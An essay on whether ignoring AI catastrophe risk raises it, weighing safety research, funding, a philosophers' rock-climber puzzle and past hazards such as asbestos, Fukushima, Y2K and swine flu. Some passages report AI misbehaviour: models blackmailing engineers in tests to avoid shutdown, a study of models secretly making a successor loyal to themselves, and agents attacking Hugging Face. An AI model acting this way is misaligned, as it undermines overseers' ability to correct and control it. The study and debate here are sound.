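An asteroid follows the same orbit whether astronomers fear it or have never heard of it. People might manage to deflect it, so the damage depends partly on them, but its approach does not. With AI, people decide whether to build a dangerous system in the first place, as well as how well to protect themselves from it. This is the basis of an argument that ignoring the danger makes it worse:

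1. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how good the safeguards are.
2. Good safeguards take effort, including research, testing and rules.
3. People make more effort when they believe the risk is real.
4. So widespread disbelief raises the probability of a catastrophe.

The argument is not evidence that any risk exists. If no AI could ever cause a catastrophe, laughing at the idea would do no harm. The argument matters most to people who think the risk is small but real, because they may be assuming that somebody else will take it seriously.

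### Estimates that assume the effort

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system. Without special effort, safeguards fail 20% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. With effort, they fail 10% of the time, and the risk falls to 5%.

A minister might hear that the risk is 5%, decide that this is low enough, and cancel the safety programme. But the risk was 5% only because of the programme, so cancelling it would bring the risk back up to 10%.

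It is a mistake to treat a 5% risk estimate as fixed when deciding whether to keep up the work that holds the risk that low. Not everyone who hears "5%" and relaxes is making this mistake. Some may mean that the present effort is enough and does not need to grow, which is consistent with the estimate. A single researcher who hears the figure and works on malaria instead hardly changes the total effort, so the risk is about 5% either way.

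Sometimes no single estimate of a risk can stay accurate once people believe it. Suppose people will work to reduce a risk only if they think it is above 7%, and their work would cut it from 10% to 5%. If a forecaster tells them the risk is 10%, they do the work and it falls to 5%. If the forecaster then says 5%, they stop and it goes back to 10%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving both figures, 10% without the work and 5% with it.

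Published estimates of AI risk rarely give separate figures for what would happen with and without precautions. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that this figure already assumes humanity makes a significant effort to reduce the risk, and that without this effort it would probably be far higher. It is therefore a mistake to quote Ord's 10% as a reason to do less. People can also make the opposite mistake of estimating how dangerous AI would be if nobody took precautions and presenting the result as a forecast.

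### How much safety research achieves

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the first two steps of the argument mathematically. Safety research builds knowledge, and knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period in which AI becomes more powerful.

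The model's reference case has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, which corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. If research halved *H*, the probability would fall to 50%, and halving *H* again would reduce it to about 29%. Safety research has diminishing returns in the model because part of what researchers learn grows only with the square root of the share of resources spent on safety. Developers would have to quadruple that share to double this part.

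The model shows what follows if safety research works, but it is poor evidence that the research does work, because nobody has measured how much a month of it achieves. The model's figure for this comes from fitting the model to a judgement about the risk.

The faults Anthropic found in its own models are a better reason to think that effort matters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic checked for such behaviour during training, and this was one of several problems it found. According to a shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, almost all of the company's training in good behaviour had used ordinary chats and none had covered tool use, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an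 agent.

Researchers found that gap because they took misalignment seriously enough to test for it. But a company has good commercial reasons to fix a product that blackmails people, whether or not its managers believe AI could cause a catastrophe. So the third step of the argument is weak for faults that would show up in normal use. It is stronger for faults that appear only in rare situations or that a system hides, because customers won't complain about those until it is too late.

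Little effort has gone into AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022, and that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The first two figures are out of date, because AI companies have since hired many more safety researchers. The figures also don't show that disbelief in the risk kept the effort small. Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, so many people seem to want the work done without doing it themselves.

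Medicine has a clearer case of people's beliefs keeping a risk high. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the history of anaesthesia. From the 1950s, it killed between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. In the 1980s anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate fell by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers had studied the deaths extensively before then, so anaesthetists hadn't lacked information. The scholars Hyman and Silver think anaesthetists had got used to a rate that was very good by hospital standards, and saw each death as sad but unavoidable. They acknowledged the risk but had stopped believing they could lower it, which had much the same effect as denying it.

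### Missing rules

Disbelief can also keep bills from becoming law, but it is hard to separate from other reasons for opposing them. Swoboda and colleagues describe how Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He said it could burden the state's AI companies and slow innovation. He also thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which is an objection to the bill's design rather than its purpose.

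Newsom's veto is weak evidence for the argument. Supporters of the bill could say that he would have accepted the burden if he had thought a catastrophe at all likely, and they may be right, but a politician who fears a catastrophe can still think a particular law would do nothing to prevent it. The veto does show that people who believe in the danger need to persuade politicians that it is real and that their remedy would work.

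### The cost of speaking up

People who believe in a danger may keep quiet, like the students in the smoke-filled room, and their silence persuades others that nobody is worried. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes something similar in 2015, when anyone who said seriously that superintelligence might kill everybody got puzzled looks and little sympathy, even from people in the technology industry.

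Russell gives examples of how prominent people responded to such concerns in those years. Etzioni accused Musk and Hawking of Luddism. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Russell replies that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of being against electricity for pointing out that a reactor needs controls. He suspects that many AI researchers were defending their own group.

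Some employees have also faced legal pressure. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks.

Pinker thinks social pressure instead favors people who raise alarms. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that people who spread fear can seem serious and responsible, while calmer people seem complacent and naive. Both accounts are plausible because they describe different audiences. A gloomy book may sell well to the public while its author's colleagues scoff at it. The stigma has also faded a good deal inside the AI companies, where more than a thousand employees signed a warning in July 2026. Stigma is therefore now a better explanation of why safety work started late than of why there isn't more of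 it today.

### A benefit that everyone shares

Believing that a risk is real is not enough to make people work on reducing it when they can benefit from protection that someone else pays for. Economists call such protection a public good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes extinction risk as a market failure because a person who pays to reduce it gets no noticeable benefit.

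Suppose a programme would cost $8 billion and lower everyone's chance of death by one in a million. If every life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $10 per person. That comes to $80 billion for the 8 billion people alive, ten times the cost. But Americans would receive only about $3.4 billion of that benefit, so a US government that counted only American lives would refuse to pay, even if every official believed in the danger. A company that counted only its own staff and shareholders would have even less reason to pay.

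The same reasoning can lead people who believe in the danger to add to it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* imagines an engineer at OpenAI who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. If the engineer quit, OpenAI would carry on, and if OpenAI closed, Google would carry on. Staying hardly changes the risk, and it pays a very large salary. The supplement treats this as only part of the explanation for what happens at the companies, and gives more weight to ordinary optimism and to people getting used to enormous risks.

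Even if every official and engineer believed in the danger, the effort to prevent it might still fall far short. Taxes can solve this problem within a country, but nobody can tax the whole world, so governments would have to agree on who pays. But they are very unlikely to negotiate such an agreement about a danger they don't believe in.

### Pinker and Russell on the culture of safety

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that people who warn about AI forget how good rich societies have become at making technology safe. At the start of the 20th century, these societies tolerated very high numbers of deaths and injuries in factories, in homes and on the roads. Then governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and changed designs and rules. Death rates from these accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and in many cases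 by 99%. Pinker finds it absurd to think that engineers with these habits would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

Russell replies that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong and finding ways to prevent it, so it makes no sense to cite that culture as a reason to stop pointing out the risks of AI. He adds that the same culture did not prevent the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

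Russell is right that nobody can rely on a culture of safety while asking the people in it to keep quiet, which would repeat the minister's mistake. But in his newspaper essay, Pinker does call for people to rank the threats, work out how to reduce them and get on with it. He counts annihilation by AI among the false alarms. Russell's reply doesn't show that Pinker is wrong about this, because a safety engineer can report a fault that doesn't exist.

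Pinker's account of how technology became safe gives a stronger reason for doubt. Engineers learned from statistics on the thousands of small accidents that happened in factories and on roads every year. AI already causes small accidents, and companies did learn from the Hugging Face attack. But this kind of learning works much less well for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, or for an accident so large that nobody can learn from it afterwards. The improvement Pinker describes also took most of a century.

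### Founders who feared what they built

People who think that attention to AI risk makes AI more dangerous can point to the history of AI companies. Shortly before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he later started xAI. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Anthropic was also founded partly because of worries about safety.

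*Making Sense of the Death Race*, which quotes Altman and Musk, suggests that around 2015 a talented executive could get attention and a few tens of millions of dollars by telling worried donors that AI might end the world. Its authors knew many of the people involved, but they offer this as a suspicion they can't prove.

A warning could attract people to the thing it warns about. If a machine could defeat all of humanity, whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Someone who believes this, and who trusts themselves more than their rivals, has a reason to build it first.

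Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT made people excited about AI, which brought in investment and also made more people worried.

This is a good answer to critics who blame the warnings of 2023, but it doesn't address the earlier ones. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, was founded partly out of fear of AI. If its founders had never worried about superintelligence, somebody else would probably have released a similar chatbot, because researchers at Google had already invented the transformer. But it might have come a year or two later, and nobody can say how much difference that would have made.

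Countries can react the same way founders do. Pinker notes that American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, though the gap turned out not to exist. Some AI researchers now say they have to build superintelligence because China will if they don't.

Pinker also worries that people who hear too many warnings will give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This is weak evidence, because people who are already gloomy may be more likely to agree with gloomy statements. Someone can look after their family and still vote for safety rules.

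### Safety research that makes a better product

Safety research can also help speed up AI, as Christiano's did when OpenAI used a version of his team's method to train ChatGPT. A chatbot that follows instructions and rarely insults its users is safer but also much easier to sell, so if ChatGPT started the investment boom, this research helped start it.

A defender of the research can say it was less responsible for making chatbots useful than it seems, because companies had every reason to look for another way and would have found one. But by the same reasoning, the research did less to make chatbots better behaved than its supporters claim, because companies would have found another way to do that too.

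### Training AI on stories about hostile AI

Language models learn from text that includes novels about murderous computers and papers about how AI might deceive its makers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text may behave like the AIs described in it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch and changed only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of made-up documents, equal to about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

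They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model instead of to its developers. The table shows the share of cases in which each model chose the bad action. The documents the researchers had added covered situations similar to those in the first group of questions but not the second.

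| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but the experiment only modestly supports the idea that warnings make AI dangerous. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the first figure by six points and left the second unchanged. Random choice would produce the bad action 50% of the time, so even the worst-scoring model had, on average, almost no preference for it. The filter also removed general discussion of AI along with the hostile portrayals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 45% to 31% came from removing warnings.

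The models then went through the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe. Even after this training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from good examples. The model that had learned from extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training could correct a familiar fault more easily. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

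Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far less capable than the best ones, and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. They were able to train only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Anthropic has made a bolder claim about its own models. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying that the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil", and that its later training made the behaviour neither worse nor better. To check this, Anthropic repeated a reduced version of the later training on a smaller model, and the bad behaviour fell only slightly before levelling off. That is decent evidence that the later training failed to remove the behaviour, but it doesn't show which text the behaviour came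 from.

Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic blamed fiction. If that is right, safety researchers are hardly responsible, because novelists and film-makers were inventing evil computers long before most of those researchers started work. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) treats expert writing as the greater concern, since experts who discuss future superintelligence mostly focus on how it could go wrong. It also predicts that this will matter less if AI develops gradually, because each new model will then learn mainly from evidence about its immediate predecessors, most of which behaved well.

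Even if the warnings do some harm, silence would be a poor remedy, because developers can probably deal with the problem themselves. Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. The researchers got most of the benefit by adding the examples only in the last tenth of the first stage of training, and their models lost just 2 to 4 percentage points on average in tests of ability.

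### The example with a faster race

The earlier example assumed that attention improves the safeguards and has no effect on whether anyone builds dangerous AI. Suppose instead that the warnings attract founders and money, so the chance of someone building it rises from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that competition makes developers hurry, so work on safeguards cuts their failure rate only to 15%.

| What people do | Chance of dangerous AI | Chance that safeguards fail | Risk of catastrophe |
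|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the danger | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Make an effort, with no side effects | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Make an effort, but attract more developers | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Make an effort, but in a hurry | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Make an effort in a hurry and attract more developers | 80% | 15% | 12% |

With both side effects, the risk is 12%, which is higher than if everyone had ignored the danger. With only one of them, the risk is lower than if everyone had ignored it. If the chance of dangerous AI rises to 80%, paying attention to the danger still lowers the risk as long as safeguards fail less than 12.5% of the time.

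Attention can also make dangerous AI less likely. If warnings led governments to restrict it, and the chance of anyone building it fell to 40%, the risk with good safeguards would be only 4%. The pauses of 2026 suggest this can happen, at least for a few weeks at a time. But slowing down isn't always safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* distinguishes the danger of reaching a new level of ability from the danger of staying at one. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but it also prolongs the time people live with systems they can't yet control.

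Most of the harmful side effects of warnings about AI so far seem to have come from telling people how powerful AI could become, which was hard to avoid while few people believed it. In 2026, hundreds of billions of dollars are already going into AI, so one more warning is unlikely to attract many developers who would otherwise have stayed away. This makes the case for keeping quiet weaker than it was in 2015.

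### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures themselves may be dangerous. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls. If she falls now, she may break a bone, but if she falls from higher up, she will die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

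The three philosophers apply this reasoning to AI:

1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so people should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.
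5. Therefore people should not make AI safer.

They present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising a surgeon's knife, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous knives.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent any failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that safety has to be nearly perfect, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Even if AI helped with safety, the balance between protection and danger would still fluctuate, and safety would fail if the danger outweighed the protection even once.

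The first premise doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that without safety measures, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With them, there is a 95% chance that it never fails and a 5% chance that it fails later and kills a million. The measures then raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 50,000. With these death tolls, they would have to prevent failure more than 99% of the time to reduce expected deaths.

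Another reply challenges the second premise by proposing mitigation, which means limiting the damage when AI fails, much as a net would help the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation will be hampered by the same fallible people and devices, and that some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone. If mitigation also delays failures, the failures will be worse when they come.

One reply, called holism, is that it is a mistake to focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then be the much larger one on the town. Likewise, if a catastrophe will happen whatever people do, they may as well prevent the smaller disasters before it. Other holists think that people would learn more from a larger first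 failure, or that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure a catastrophe is coming, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. Preventing small disasters could also bring the large one closer, because an AI that seems safe will attract more funding. They tell people who hope to learn from failures that trying again changes nothing, because the same argument applies to each new attempt.

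That last answer is the weakest part of their case. A climber who falls starts again from the ground, but AI developers start again from almost where they were, because they still have their chips, their models and what they have learned. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run less than seven weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If development resumes after every failure, refusing to make AI safer does not keep it weak and only adds smaller disasters before the large one, as in the case of the village.

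The argument is much stronger if an early disaster would stop AI development for decades. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and governments might react very differently to 10,000 deaths. But people who refused to make AI safer for this reason would be letting thousands die in the hope of frightening everyone else into stopping.

The argument doesn't apply to some protections. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to developing antiviral drugs against a disease that AI might spread, unless the drugs encourage people to build more powerful AI sooner. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock face could be a great idea. The handles would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. Properly isolating test systems is the same kind of protection, because it makes an AI agent's escape harder and limits how far the agent can get if it does escape.

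## What other hazards show about missed and false alarms

The rock climber example is hypothetical, but people have often had to decide whether to act on a warning before anyone could prove it right. For several hazards outside AI, enough time has passed to see what happened and roughly how much harm or expense resulted.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about two-thirds of textile workers who had handled asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain then ordered factories to control the dust, but the rules covered only part of the industry and inspectors hardly enforced them. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in miners and in people who had only lived nearby. Britain did not ban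 the last type of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear, and it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

According to a Dutch estimate, if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 people and saved €19 billion. Expecting a ban by 1965 is more reasonable than expecting one in 1898. The EU's European Environment Agency cited the estimate in 2001 in a collection of 14 cases. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* notes that in some of these cases people ignored even "loud and late" warnings.

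A second collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added the case of leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a plant in New Jersey. At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anybody noticed. A committee of experts spent seven months examining drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for longer studies. For decades, researchers paid by the industry did most of that work. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans.

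The committee's doubt was reasoned, since it had looked at evidence and named the further evidence it wanted. The government's mistake was to leave the search for that evidence to people with an interest in finding nothing.

### The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its backup power. Three reactors melted down. The plant stood 10 metres above the sea, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres.

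TEPCO had received better information. In 2002 a government research body said that a large tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO used this forecast to calculate that waves could reach 15.7 metres. Executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura reminded a regulators' panel that an enormous tsunami had hit the region in 869. TEPCO gave regulators its 15.7-metre figure four days before the disaster.

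The Fukushima evacuation killed far more people than radiation is projected to. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015 and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, but in 2025 a higher court overturned that order because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami. Scientists had disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and a sea wall would have been expensive. Still, TEPCO could have moved some backup generators uphill and waterproofed the electrical rooms without waiting for seismologists to agree.

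The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and survived a wave about 13 metres high. During planning decades earlier, Yanosuke Hirai, an executive at the company that owned the plant, knew about the tsunami of 869 and had insisted on a site almost 15 metres above the sea.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured this loss, and manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven. The United States still banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

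In 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before researchers had firmly established what was causing the loss. The first cuts were modest, but the treaty let governments tighten them as evidence came in, which they soon did.

A United Nations assessment published in January 2023 projected that the ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites an earlier United Nations estimate that cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures come from models, because cases that never occurred can't be counted.

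Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to profit from selling substitutes. But the case shows that governments can act on a calculation before much damage is visible, and can start with small measures.

### The year 2000 and the preparedness paradox

In 1994, while countries were still phasing out CFCs, the book *Eco-Sanity* listed the destruction of the ozone layer among exaggerated environmental scares. People who prevent a disaster often face this reaction because their success makes the warning look like a false alarm, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

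The best-known example is the year-2000 computer problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but few managers paid attention until the 1990s, when the consultant Peter de Jager and others took up the subject. Companies and governments then checked and repaired their systems. Estimates put the cost at $300 billion or more worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States.

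The Y2K bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. The United States lost information from some spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and over 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

A quiet New Year is weak evidence about whether the repairs were necessary. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the faults would have caused a disaster if left unfixed, and that repairs were 95% likely to prevent it. The chance of seeing no disaster would then be 95% if the danger was real and 100% if it was not, so seeing none would lower their estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

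The experience of people who didn't prepare is more informative. Suppose a country that made no repairs had only a 20% chance of escaping disaster if the danger was real. If it escaped, the same person's estimate that the danger was real should fall from 50% to about 17%.

Some countries came close to providing this test. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent comparatively little, but had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that many schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries also did little and were fine. He thought most organisations would have done better to wait and fix faults as they appeared.

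Defenders of the spending reply that repair teams found many real faults. As early as 1997, a grocer in Michigan was suing the supplier of cash registers that crashed when customers used credit cards expiring in 2000. Countries that started late also relied less on computers, and they could use software that American and British programmers had already repaired. If so, Italy's good luck was partly due to their work.

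Both sides seem partly right. Banks, hospitals and power companies could not sensibly have waited for their systems to fail on the same morning. But the experience of the late starters suggests that many others replaced equipment they could have left alone, and the preparedness paradox does not justify that waste. Anyone can say that precautions prevented a disaster, so the claim needs support from a comparison like this one.

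### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American health officials were worried because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and because one theory held that epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next due in 1977. Experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. Ford later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

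About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme. It had cost the federal government over $100 million and state and local agencies $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits roughly doubled the federal cost.

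The alarm was false, but that alone does not make the decision bad. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. Suppose vaccination would have prevented half of a similar financial loss, or $3.5 billion. A programme costing $224 million, including lawsuits, was then worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Given what was known in March 1976, it was reasonable to put the chance higher.

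A fairer criticism is that officials failed to reconsider. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long, and vaccine had reached people too late in 1957. But the committee never properly discussed the idea. Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild, including one in which British researchers infected six volunteers and only four developed minor symptoms. Making the vaccine in advance was a cheap way to save time, but injecting 40 million healthy people exposed them to a new risk. Officials could have made the vaccine and waited for another outbreak before using it.

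### Deaths from dearer electricity in Japan

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its other reactors as well, the last of them in May 2012. Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas, and household electricity became as much as 38% dearer in some regions. Neidell and colleagues estimated how many people died as a result, using monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. They worked in three steps:

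1. They compared cities where prices had risen by different amounts. When electricity became 10% dearer, households used about 3% less of it, with the clearest response in winter.
2. They measured how cold weather affects deaths. Each extra hour below 0°C raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C.
3. They checked whether cold was deadlier when electricity was dear. A 10% price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of each freezing hour, or roughly a third of the total.

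From these results they calculated that higher prices had caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's people. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be over 4,500.

The method is careful. The effect appeared only in freezing weather, and in deaths from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to cause. It also remained when the researchers left out the coldest regions. But they seem to attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown, and prices also rose by 15% in the Chugoku region, which had got only 3% of its power from reactors. Oil was expensive in those years, so some of the rise would probably have happened without the shutdown.

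An early draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), suggested in its abstract that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The later version keeps this in the text but not the abstract. The claim depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 deaths from the evacuation and projected radiation combined.

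It is also the wrong comparison for judging the decision, because closing the other reactors could only lower the chance of another accident. Suppose, to invent a figure, that running them for four more years carried a 5% chance of a second accident as deadly as the first. Shutting them down would then have saved about 68 lives on average, far fewer than even the lower estimate of deaths from cold. The case for the shutdown is stronger if a second accident could have been much worse, or if regulators needed the time to make the reactors safe. Counting deaths from the extra air pollution, which the study left out, would weaken it.

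### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons faced a possible catastrophe with no precedent. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely, but the question seemed important enough for a fuller study.

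A reaction can spread through the air only if fusing nitrogen produces heat faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. In their study, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react and still found that the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach.

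Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, finds the end of their report less than reassuring, because they called further work "highly desirable". He points out that the first test went ahead in July 1945 anyway. But the report he cites is dated 1946, so its closing words are uncertain evidence of what the people in charge believed a year earlier.

This is a good example of taking a remote danger seriously with little effort. A few people worked on the problem without having to stop the project, and they could say in advance what result would have been alarming. But calculations can leave something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands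 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Häggström sees a parallel with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research. The caveats are similar, but the physicists could calculate from a tested theory, while AI developers have to rely much more on testing their models.

### Counting the false alarms

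Critics of the precautionary principle often claim that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for examples and found 88 alleged cases. In a 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner list all 88 and conclude that only four were false alarms.

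| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

One of the four was swine flu. Another was the artificial sweetener saccharin. From 1977 the United States required it to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism does not operate in people. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria, and in 1971 the government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize to offset expected losses from a crop disease, which turned out to be much milder than it had been the year before.

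The count is good evidence that critics had used many poor examples. Acid rain, second-hand smoke and the ozone hole were all on their lists. But the count doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because a case qualifies as one only if regulators acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Proving that something is harmless is difficult, so many false alarms could remain among the 32 unsettled cases for decades. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

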